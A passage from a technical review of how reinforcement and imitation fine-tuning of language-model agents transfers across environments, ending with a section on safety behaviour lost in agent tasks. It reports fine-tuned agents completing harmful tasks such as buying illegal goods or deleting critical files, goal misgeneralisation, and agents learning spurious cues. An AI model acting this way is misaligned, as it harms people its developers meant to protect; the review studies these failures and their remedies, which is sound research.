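| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.23 |

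Training in WebShop added 57.9 points in WebShop and an average of 4.75 points in other environments. Across all five agents, the average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. The 3-billion-parameter model had a similar gain of 3.3 points in unfamiliar environments.

Much of this small gain comes from one test environment, BabyAI, where all four agents trained in other environments improved by 6 to 13 points. Without those results, the average gain in unfamiliar environments falls to 1.7 points.

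The clearest success is the agent that trained in SearchQA and gained 18.5 points in WebShop. Before training, the model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search bar, which returned many irrelevant products. After training on questions, it searched for the important details and found them more reliably in the results. This skill works for the same reason in both environments. Training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points.

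The worst result came after training in BabyAI, when the WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Unlike the other four environments, BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent came to depend on this list and could no longer work out valid actions without it.

Their own results give reasons to doubt this explanation. The smaller model also trained with the list, but its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The larger model improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which have no list and reject invalid commands. When it trained in SearchQA before BabyAI, it still scored 44.4 in WebShop. In *How Does Scaffolding Affect Cross-Environment Generalization in LLM RL Fine-Tuning?*, a Stanford course project, Liu and Sjöqvist tested the explanation in controlled experiments and rejected it. They blame the range of tasks in training and doubt that redesigning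 the interface would be enough to improve transfer.

Xi and colleagues also try to explain why some environments are easier to transfer to. They argue that TextCraft and BabyAI require little background knowledge, whereas ALFWorld and SearchQA check commands strictly and give little feedback. But TextCraft and ALFWorld are identical on all five properties they use to classify environments, which include strict checking, background knowledge and frequent rewards. Training in other environments still raised the larger model's TextCraft score by 4.2 points on average and lowered its ALFWorld score by 1.4. The classification must be missing something, possibly how informative the error messages are. A later version of the study, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls transfer "unstable" instead of "weaker", which fits the results better.

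### Training in several environments

If one environment is too narrow, developers can train in several. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. Training in the second environment lowered the model's score in the first by only 2.0 points on average. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA.

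However, training in the first environment didn't generally improve scores in the second. Agents trained in the first and then the second scored higher than agents trained only in the second in just 5 of the 20 pairs, and they scored 2.3 points lower on average, although Xi and colleagues write that the final scores match or exceed those from training in the second environment alone.

The order of training also affected scores in environments the agent had not yet seen. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0. Xi and colleagues think the first order worked better because it goes from easy to hard. The first order also led to a higher score in ALFWorld, but that score, 24.1, was below the untrained model's 26.6.

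Training on a mixture of all five environments gave about the same final scores as training on them one after another. Both approaches are useful to a developer who knows where the agent will work. The scores don't show whether variety in training helps in an unfamiliar environment, because all five were in the training data.

To study variety properly, researchers need many more environments, and some now generate them. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) grades its generated environments by how much they differ from those used in training. Average scores rose by 0.56 on held-out tasks from the training families and by 0.63 in new families of optimisation problems, but by only 0.24 and 0.16 in two groups of families that changed the structure of the decision or restricted how much the agent could probe.

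*Rufus-Air* (2026) reports gains on separate benchmarks for a model trained on about 2,000 tasks from a collection of 1,000 synthetic environments, each with its own database and about 35 tools. The model's score rose by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, and by 9.8 on Tau2-Retail, which simulates retail customer service. These are larger than the average gains Xi and colleagues found, but the test tasks resemble the training tasks more closely than in their study. Comparing this model with one trained on 2,000 tasks from only a few environments would show how much of the gain comes from the variety of environments.

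The tasks an agent practises may affect transfer as much as the environment it practises in. *State2State* (2026) trained agents in SciWorld before reinforcement training in ALFWorld. Training derived from exploring how SciWorld behaves improved the later ALFWorld results, while the same amount of reinforcement training on SciWorld's human-written tasks transferred much less.

### Which training environments do the least damage

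Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, looked for properties of a training environment that predict how well an agent will do in other environments. They used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and four environments. The model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld at first, so they prepared two starting models. They trained the first with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. They trained the second to imitate mostly expert attempts at SciWorld, along with some of the first model's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

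Each starting model then received 150 steps of reinforcement learning in a single environment. The table gives success rates for the second starting model, averaged over three runs.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% | |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | −6.7 points |
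| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% | −2.2 |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell. (Another table in the paper gives 17.8% instead of 30.5% for training in ALFWorld and testing in WebShop, which would make that drop larger.) Xi and colleagues, by contrast, found mostly small gains.

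One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues' models could already issue valid commands. A model that lacks such basics can learn them in any environment, whereas further training of a model that has them may mainly specialise it to the training environment. The choice of base model also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen3 and a Gemma 3 model on the same mathematics problems, and their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions.

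The realism of a training environment predicted little about how well training transferred. ALFWorld simulates ordinary chores and has commands similar to SciWorld's, but training there lowered SciWorld scores more than training on Sokoban's box puzzles did. Liu and colleagues propose two other properties as predictors. State information richness is how much the agent must read at each step, measured as the average number of characters in a state. Planning complexity is how hard it is to plan a long sequence of actions, measured as the average number of steps in an attempt. Both averages come from 128 attempts by the second starting model in each environment, with every failed attempt counted as 50 steps.

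| Environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Damage elsewhere (1 = least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

Neither state length nor attempt length alone ranks the environments correctly by damage. The rank correlation with low damage is 0.4 for state length and 0.6 for attempt length, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only four environments, a random ordering would do at least as well 38% and 21% of the time, respectively.

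The measures are also crude. A Sokoban state is long partly because it repeats the rules and lists the coordinates of every wall, although the puzzle is a grid of only 36 squares. Attempt length depends mostly on the failure rate, because each failure counts as 50 steps. Sokoban, SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop rank in the same order by attempt length and by failure rate, so the result might mean only that environments where the model often fails do less damage.

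Another explanation is that agents lose more in other environments when they gain more in the one they were trained in. Liu and colleagues tested this by training for longer. After 300 steps, Sokoban's gain had grown from 35.7 to 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's 60.6, but its average loss elsewhere was smaller, at 4.7 points compared with 6.7. The size of the gain therefore isn't the whole explanation, but it does seem to matter, since the extra training raised the average loss from 3.7 to 4.7 points for Sokoban and from 2.2 to 4.0 for SciWorld.

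### Adding irrelevant details

Liu and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment in which they lengthened the states themselves, adding irrelevant details to what the agent read in half of its training attempts. In ALFWorld these were sentences about extra objects, such as a cracked cup. In WebShop they were advertisements and unsuitable products, and in Sokoban they were objects the player couldn't reach. The goals, commands and rewards stayed the same. The table gives the average success rate in the environments not used in the reinforcement training.

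| Starting model | Trained in | Before this training | Trained without details | Trained with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ALFWorld | 23.5% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| First | WebShop | 19.2% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| First | Sokoban | 30.1% | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| Second | ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| Second | WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| Second | Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

The details raised the success rate in all six cases, by 1 to 5 percentage points, or 6% to 33% in relative terms. (For the first starting model, the paper reports larger relative gains than its success rates imply.) Scores in the training environment rose or fell by at most 4 points. Because the researchers changed only the details, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of four environments that differ in many ways.

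Even so, the details only reduced the damage. All the averages stayed below those of the starting models, and only one of the 15 individual scores rose above its starting level. That was the second model's score in ALFWorld after training in WebShop, which rose from 21.9% to 25.8%.

It is also unclear why the details helped. They made the states both longer and randomly varied, so an agent was less able to rely on the exact wording or position of familiar text. Researchers could test whether length alone has the effect by adding the same long passage to every state. Random details can weaken only the cues they disturb, so a refund agent could rely on its priority tag just as easily in a longer message.

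### Reasoning and earlier supervised training

Liu and colleagues also trained agents to act without writing out their reasoning first. In unfamiliar environments, these agents scored lower than agents trained with reasoning in 13 of 17 comparisons, and 6 percentage points lower on average across all 17. After training in ALFWorld, the second starting model scored 30.5% on WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% without it.

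Agents sometimes scored higher in the training environment without reasoning. The first starting model reached 77.0% in ALFWorld without reasoning and 73.0% with it, and the second reached 74.8% in Sokoban without reasoning and 49.8% with it. Liu and colleagues infer that reasoning makes agents less likely to learn patterns that work only in one environment.

That is plausible, but these agents also could not reason during the test. An untrained model might do equally badly in WebShop without reasoning. To find out what training contributed, researchers could test the starting models without reasoning, or let the agents trained without reasoning use it during the test.

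Earlier supervised training helped the models retain some skills during reinforcement training but left others more likely to decline. After reinforcement training in Sokoban, the first starting model's WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, while the second's fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The second model had earlier been trained to imitate attempts at WebShop, many of them unsuccessful, but had no examples from Sokoban. Reinforcement training in WebShop lowered its Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the first model's barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.8%.

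Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should include as many environments as possible in such supervised training. The evidence for the protective effect is fairly consistent. The evidence for the harm comes only from Sokoban, where the scores are low and the differences are about 4 or 5 points. Both starting models had also already trained on WebShop, so it is not an entirely new environment in these experiments.

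### Missing knowledge, lost skills and shortcuts

An agent may fail in a new environment simply because it has never learned how to do the task. Ferraz and colleagues tested this by giving agents two recorded attempts at similar tasks, chosen automatically from a collection. Adding these examples to the prompt raised the fine-tuned Ministral model's success rate on untrained ALFWorld task types from 34.4% to 67.2%. The rate reached 88.5% when the model was also fine-tuned with such examples. The agent could therefore still succeed at the new tasks despite its habits from training, and much of what it lacked was information that two examples could supply and practice in using them.

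Examples helped less in SciWorld. The same model solved 15.6% of the task types it was not trained on without examples, 28.1% with them, and 42.2% when its fine-tuning also included examples. Other causes may matter more there, or the examples may be less useful.

The agent that Xi and colleagues trained in BabyAI completed fewer WebShop tasks after training than before. Missing knowledge can't explain this drop, so the training must have weakened or displaced something the agent already had, possibly a general skill such as keeping track of long pages. Xi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify failed WebShop attempts. Losing track of earlier results or repeating finished steps made up 21.9% of failures among agents trained in other environments, compared with 4.3% among agents trained in WebShop. But an agent that can't operate a shop may repeat itself for many reasons, so the classification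 doesn't identify the cause.

To show that an agent relies on a feature, researchers have to change only that feature, as Gu and colleagues did when they renamed commands. In BabyAI, researchers could remove the list of available actions and compare the drop in the trained agent's performance with the drop in the untrained model's.

*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) removes a suspected shortcut from training. An agent that learns to search by answering questions about the real world can earn a reward by recalling facts from Wikipedia, without learning to search well. The researchers therefore trained agents with reinforcement learning in fictional worlds generated by rules, where no memorised fact could help. The agents had to break each question into parts, find the right documents and combine what they read. Their skills transferred consistently to searches about the real world. More complicated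 fictional worlds didn't always help, and could make transfer worse when the added complexity rewarded a new shortcut.

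## Imitation and reinforcement compared when the rules change

Many researchers expect reinforcement fine-tuning to cope better than imitation when a task changes. Much of this expectation comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained one model both ways and then changed the rules of the task. Later experiments traced much of the difference between the methods to the training data, especially prompts that never varied and answers without reasoning.

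### New rules for a card game and a city walk

In the first task, the model gets four playing cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second task, the model follows written directions through real city streets. During training, it turns by naming compass directions such as "northeast", but in the test it must use relative directions such as "slightly left". The prompt always states the current rule.

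Chu and colleagues briefly trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model by imitation, then continued with either more imitation or reinforcement. During reinforcement, a checking program gave feedback on each wrong answer, and the model could try again.

They compared the methods at equal computation. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, where N is the number of parameters, and processing a token during an attempt takes 2N. They estimate that reinforcement in the card game processes six tokens during attempts for each token it trains on, so each trained token takes 6N + 6 × 2N = 18N operations. Imitation takes 6N, so it can train on three times as many tokens with the same computation.

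The table gives scores under the new rules. For navigation, they are the share of single steps that match the expert's.

| Task | Starting model | After more imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Imitation destroyed an ability the model already had. The gains from reinforcement were much smaller, and in navigation with images, models trained by either method completed no more than 1% of whole routes under the new rule.

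Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. After training in New York, they tested it on 18 routes in nine cities. The starting model completed 3 routes, the imitation model 2 and the reinforcement model 14. When they trained on black cards and tested on red ones, reinforcement raised success from 23.6% to 41.2%, while imitation lowered it to 13.7%. The card result is weaker evidence about the effect of the shift, because imitation did badly on the image version even with familiar cards, staying below about 30% in ten more runs with other settings.

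"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" tested whether imitation merely needed more varied data by adding wrong attempts and the checker's comments to the training examples. The score under the new card rule still fell, and the paper concluded that memorisation comes from imitation itself. But the jack, queen and king still counted as 10 in all these examples, so the model could fit them without using the rule.

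### Prompts that never vary

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with the card game and Sokoban. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to imitate an expert's moves. It solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none of those where the prompt replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with letters, numbers or symbols.

They then built a fake environment in which the prompt specified numbers as commands but only the old words worked. The model solved 93% of these puzzles. It could still play Sokoban, but it ignored the sentence that explained the commands.

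To fix this, the researchers gave the four directions new random names in every training example and explained the names in the prompt. For the card game, they similarly varied the values of the face cards. They also tried adding written reasoning to the expert's answers. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates, averaged over three sets of new names, three kinds of harder puzzle and two new card values (5 and 7). The last column gives the results for the rule that Chu and colleagues tested.

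| Training | Ordinary Sokoban | Renamed directions | Harder puzzles | Face cards worth 5 or 7 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, answers only | 98% | 0% | 39% | 24% | 6% |
| Imitation, answers and varied prompts | 91% | 88% | 32% | 71% | 7% |
| Imitation, reasoning | 100% | 58% | 46% | 90% | 86% |
| Imitation, reasoning and varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 57% | 93% | 89% |
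| Reinforcement | 90% | 67% | 27% | 84% | 80% |

Varied prompts almost eliminated the failure with renamed directions, but they did not help when face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, where reasoning improved performance instead. That rule also introduces numbers above 10, which never occur in training, so the card test of Chu and colleagues measured arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers as well as whether the model would follow a new rule.

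The comparison favours imitation in several ways. The reasoning used for imitation came from another model that Lin and colleagues had trained on each task by reinforcement. Their reinforcement runs used fixed prompts, and in Sokoban they rewarded the model for matching the expert's move instead of solving the puzzle. They also chose each method's best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) by its average score on tests that included the new rules. A Llama model trained by reinforcement was a poor baseline because it solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles.

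The fairest comparison is between reinforcement and imitation with reasoning, both with fixed prompts. Reinforcement did somewhat better with renamed directions and somewhat worse with new card values. These differences are much smaller than the one Chu and colleagues found.

### Unequal amounts of training data

Researchers have had the same dispute about models trained on mathematics, which answer questions without acting in an environment. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement trains a model on eight attempts at each problem, while imitation usually uses one solution. The researchers trained a model by imitation on the same number of attempts, about 138,000 in total, including about 98,000 with wrong final answers. On twelve tasks outside mathematics, it did about as well as a model trained by reinforcement. Imitation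 did better when 90% of the attempts came from a model trained by reinforcement and 10% from a larger model.

A developer would have to run reinforcement first to get most of that data. Part of the original gap may also be due to answer formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, one imitation model scored 1.1% and the reinforcement model 45.7%. Guessing would give roughly 10%, so the imitation model was probably failing to answer in the expected format.

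The length of training also matters. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate long mathematical reasoning. Scores in other fields often fell at first, then rose above the starting level. With the same number of training steps, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.9% on graduate-level science questions after eight passes over 2,500 examples, but 46.8% after one pass over 20,000.

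Lin and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained on answers alone. Success under new instructions usually rose briefly, then collapsed. This is probably because long reasoning contains methods that take time to learn, whereas a model that already fits bare answers under a fixed prompt has little more to learn from them. Giving both methods equal computation, as Chu and colleagues did, may therefore hurt imitation by prolonging its training.

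### Staying close to the original model

Reinforcement did much less damage than answer-only imitation, even with a fixed prompt. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that reinforcement changes the model less because it can only strengthen answers the model already gives.

Suppose a model gives four answers with probabilities of 40%, 10%, 30% and 20%, and only the first two are correct. If training keeps the correct attempts and discards the rest, it moves the model towards 80% and 20% for those two answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old one is

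0.8 × log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) = log 2 = 0.69.

No policy that is always correct can have a lower divergence. Imitating an expert who always writes the second answer would give the model a policy with a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30 and no higher accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement converges to the closest fully successful policy under certain conditions. One condition is that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which is not generally true of neural networks.

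In one study, researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use. Reinforcement barely affected its scores on unrelated tests, while imitation lowered them. The more the fine-tuned model diverged from the original on the new task, the more it forgot. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition problem.

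In the image problem, the researchers could test whether distance causes forgetting or is only correlated with it, because they could calculate which correct labels would keep the model closest to its original state. Training a model to imitate those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement did. A model that imitated answers from another model trained by reinforcement matched the results of reinforcement.

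They then tested whether the benefit came from training on the model's own answers or from lowering the probability of wrong ones. A method that only imitated the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while one that used correct and incorrect answers from outside sources behaved like ordinary imitation. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the penalty for errors.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting to on-policy data, and found that imitation causes less forgetting when developers collect new answers from the model before each pass. But forgetting was severe when all the answers came from the original model. The simplest version of the theory can't easily explain this, since no data could be closer to the original model. Repeated training on one fixed sample may push the model towards those answers.

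Forgetting old skills also differs from failing under a new rule, although the two overlap. In text navigation, the starting model already chose the right relative direction in 80.8% of steps, so a method that preserved this ability would look much better than one that erased it. Staying close to the starting model does not as easily explain why reinforcement raised the figure to 91.8%.

Lin and colleagues tested the idea more directly by penalising changes to the model's parameters during imitation. With the strongest penalty, the Llama model's success with renamed directions rose from 0% to 59%, but its success on ordinary puzzles fell from 92% to 77%. Varied prompts gave 88% with renamed directions and 91% on ordinary puzzles. Limiting parameter changes helps the model keep using the instructions, but varying the prompts works better because the model then has to use them.

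### Copying frequent actions and ignoring correct reasoning

A model that stays close to its original state also keeps its bad habits. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied these habits in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In their main test, the model presses one of several buttons at each of 50 steps, each button with a different average reward, and tries to earn as much as it can.

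To measure frequency bias, the researchers wrote histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, and the largest did so 14% of the time. This bias exists before any fine-tuning on expert trajectories and may help explain why some small agents repeat failed commands.

The largest model instead often failed to act on its own correct calculations. Schmied and colleagues asked it to use the upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus to the average reward of rarely tried buttons, and then to press the button with the highest total. Its calculations identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only about 24% of the time, and 64% of the time it pressed the best button among those it had already tried. The researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. A correct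 explanation in an agent's output is therefore weak evidence that the explanation determined its action.

Reinforcement fine-tuning reduced some of these failures. For histories with at most ten repetitions, the smallest model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but the bias stayed high after many repetitions. The share of buttons the model tried rose by 12%. Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement also narrows the knowing-doing gap. However, they measured the gap in the largest model and fine-tuned only the two smaller ones, so these figures do not show how much training narrows the gap.

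Imitation worked better than reinforcement here. Models trained on trajectories from the upper-confidence-bound rule performed about as well as the rule itself, while models trained by reinforcement still explored too little. An extra reward for trying each new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Imitation has an advantage because a good expert demonstrates exploration in every trajectory, while reinforcement can strengthen exploration only if the model already explores sometimes.

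### What accounts for the difference

Too little variety in the training prompts accounts for most of the failure to follow renamed commands. Lin and colleagues removed nearly all of this failure by varying the prompts, without changing the imitation loss. Reinforcement does not guarantee that agents will handle changed prompts either, since agents that Aissi and colleagues trained by reinforcement failed with a new prompt format.

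The states and answers in the training data account for much of the difference in forgetting, and they also affect how well a model corrects itself. When Chu and colleagues allowed ten attempts per card problem, reinforcement raised success under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points. With only one attempt, the gain was 0.48 points. Much of the benefit seems to come from practice at revising wrong answers. On-policy distillation offers similar practice on the model's own states without a reward for success.

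The objective determines what counts as a good action. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes imitation as reinforcement with a reward for reproducing the expert's trajectory. That reward gives no credit for an equally good solution that the expert did not write, while a reward for success gives full credit. Reinforcement can therefore find solutions better than the expert's, provided the model sometimes succeeds. In the card game, every run that skipped the initial imitation failed to improve. Too much imitation reduced performance under the new navigation rule to below 1%, and subsequent reinforcement did not restore it.

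### When a cue predicts every success

Imitation and reinforcement remove a spurious cue only if relying on it makes a difference in training. Reinforcement maximises the average reward, and two policies that choose the same actions in every state that occurs in training produce the same trajectories and earn the same reward. If the priority tag in the refund example marked every damaged item and no others, following it would earn the same reward as checking for damage, however accurate the reward and however many attempts the agent made.

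In the original example, the tag is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, so checking for damage gets slightly more reward. But the difference may rarely affect reinforcement. Suppose an agent follows the tag 95% of the time and GRPO compares eight attempts at each case. The chance that at least one attempt departs from the tag is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. In the other groups, all eight attempts make the same decision, so the comparison gives no signal. So only about 7 of the 20 exceptional cases will count against the tag in each pass. In imitation, the expert's answer contradicts the tag in all 20, so imitation corrects the agent more often.

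In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted such a cue in reinforcement training. Their agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. In one run, a line resembling a web-index reference preceded every factual question but no mathematics problem.

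The researchers then added the line to school mathematics problems, where searching is useless. The agent searched in 40.1% of cases with the line and 0.9% without it. An agent trained without the cue searched in 1.5% of cases with the line and 0.1% without it. Accuracy barely changed, at 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it, so a developer who looked only at final answers would probably have missed the needless searches.

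The meaning of the cue mattered. Headers that looked like computer code, when added to the factual questions instead, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. This suggests that a language model learns a misleading association more readily when the association sounds plausible, as one between "priority" and refunds might.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably a cue, an instruction about the answer format, indicated a factual question. Needless searches were common when at least 80% of the examples with the cue were factual questions, and almost disappeared at 70%. A tag that is right 98% of the time would be well above this range. The exact threshold is uncertain because each condition had only one training run of 30 steps.

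The researchers then had another model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. Needless searches fell to 0.3% or less. It is less clear whether the agent learned when to search. In training, an agent that searched exactly when the cue was present would have searched only on factual questions, so the penalty would have had no effect unless the judge rejected some of those searches. The agent may have learned only to search less. The reported search rates cover only mathematics, so rates on factual questions would help show which it learned.

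Breaking the link between the cue and success is a more direct remedy. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) used reinforcement to train models to rate image quality, with added text cues that either predicted the right rating or varied independently of it. Predictive cues improved the ratings only while the link held. Models were already sensitive to some cues before training. Reinforcement strengthened this sensitivity when the cue predicted the rating and almost removed it when the two were independent.

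## Safety behaviour that does not carry over to agent tasks

Some language models refuse a harmful request in conversation but carry out a similar one when they have tools. This is a common case, among language-model agents, of a model keeping its skills in a new situation but using them for something its developers did not want. By contrast, an agent that cannot handle a renamed command fails visibly, because it gets nothing done.

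### Skill without the intended goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the difference with small game-playing networks. In the paper's version of CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

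They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent earns little reward in the new environment because it acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. If it had died or got stuck, that would have been a failure of capability. The formal definition requires a low test reward and, on average over the agent's trajectories τ,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

The left side is the probability of the trajectory under a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward, and the right side is its probability under a mixture of policies that pursue none. A "goal" in this sense describes behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall beside the coin, although further experiments supported the simpler explanation that it had learned to move right.

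Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the test levels.

These agents learned only from one reward, but a language model has usually learned to refuse some requests before agent training begins. Developers therefore need to know whether those refusals carry over to agent tasks.

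### Harmless training data and harmful requests

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on trajectories of ordinary web browsing or coding. They then tested the agents separately on harmless tasks and on harmful ones, such as buying illegal goods or deleting critical system files. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning.

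| Model and kind of task | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5 → 17 | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 72 → 72 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 23 → 73 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70 → 85 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |
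| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41 → 70 | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51 → 84 | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

Every agent completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but not always because it refused less. On the web tasks, Llama's refusals fell from 20 to 5 of the 63 harmful tasks, while Qwen's rose from 2 to 8. Before fine-tuning, Qwen failed most of the harmful web tasks without refusing them, so it seems to have become more dangerous mainly by becoming more competent. Gemini's refusals fell by 17 percentage points and its completed harmful tasks rose by 28, so lost refusals can explain at most 17 of those 28 points.

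The prompt for web tasks includes the instruction "try your best not to reject user's demand", which may have kept refusals low from the start. Another table in the paper gives different figures for the fine-tuned Llama agents, including no refusals on the web tasks and 84% success on harmless coding tasks.

Hahm and colleagues noticed that Llama's refusals on the web tasks all began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning, the model was instead likely to open with words that start the task. Forcing its responses to begin with "I can't" raised refusals to 100% but cut its success on harmless web tasks from 22% to 10%.

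Their remedy, called PING, searches for a better opening:

1. A language model proposes several opening sentences.
2. The agent tries each one on a few harmless and harmful tasks.
3. Each sentence scores points for harmless tasks the agent does not refuse and harmful tasks it does.
4. The best sentences serve as examples for the next round of proposals.

The winning sentences say roughly that the assistant helps with constructive tasks and declines harmful ones. They raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on coding tasks, and lowered success on harmless tasks by about 2 points. The Llama coding agent still refused only 36% of harmful tasks. On harmful web tasks, Llama refused 79% when the sentence opened its own response, but 14% when a similar sentence, optimised the same way, came at the end of the user's prompt.

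Because PING does not change the model's parameters, the fine-tuned agents must still have been able to refuse. A simple classifier reading their internal activity also still reacted to harmful words in the request, although the signal had faded by the start of the response.

### Missing refusals or eroded ones

One explanation for the lost refusals is that the model learned to act on every request because its training data contained none it should refuse. The rules "always act" and "act unless the request is harmful" fit such data equally well. Another explanation is that further training of any kind weakens earlier safety behaviour.

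Hahm and colleagues never added refusals to the training data, so their results don't show which of the two explanations is right. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, trained models on both harmless trajectories and refusals of harmful agent tasks. They tested the models on AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools and 176 harmless counterparts. Refusals of the harmful tasks rose from 22% to 86% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0% to 80% for Ministral 8B. Qwen also did better on the harmless tasks, although it refused 6% of them. These results fit the explanation that the data lacked refusals, but adding refusals would also restore refusal behaviour that training had eroded.

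*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of two small models, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did. This is evidence for erosion, and it shows that the loss does not require an agent format. But mathematics problems contain nothing to refuse either, so the models may instead have learned to answer everything.

Plaut (2026) set out to measure the erosion of safety behaviour in agents directly in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. Most of the 144 simulated tasks were legitimate requests that carried risks, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. The plan failed at first because all 19 open models tested were already unsafe, typically acting at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

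Plaut therefore trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to prefer safer attempts at these tasks, then trained them again to prefer more helpful ones. The share of the safety gain that survived is

persistence = (S_both − S_helpful) / (S_safe − S_helpful),

where S is the safety score after both stages, after helpfulness training alone, or after safety training alone. It came to 84%. This is good evidence that later training does not simply erase safety behaviour learned in the agent format. However, the method penalised the second stage for moving far from the safety-trained model, which ordinary imitation does not do.

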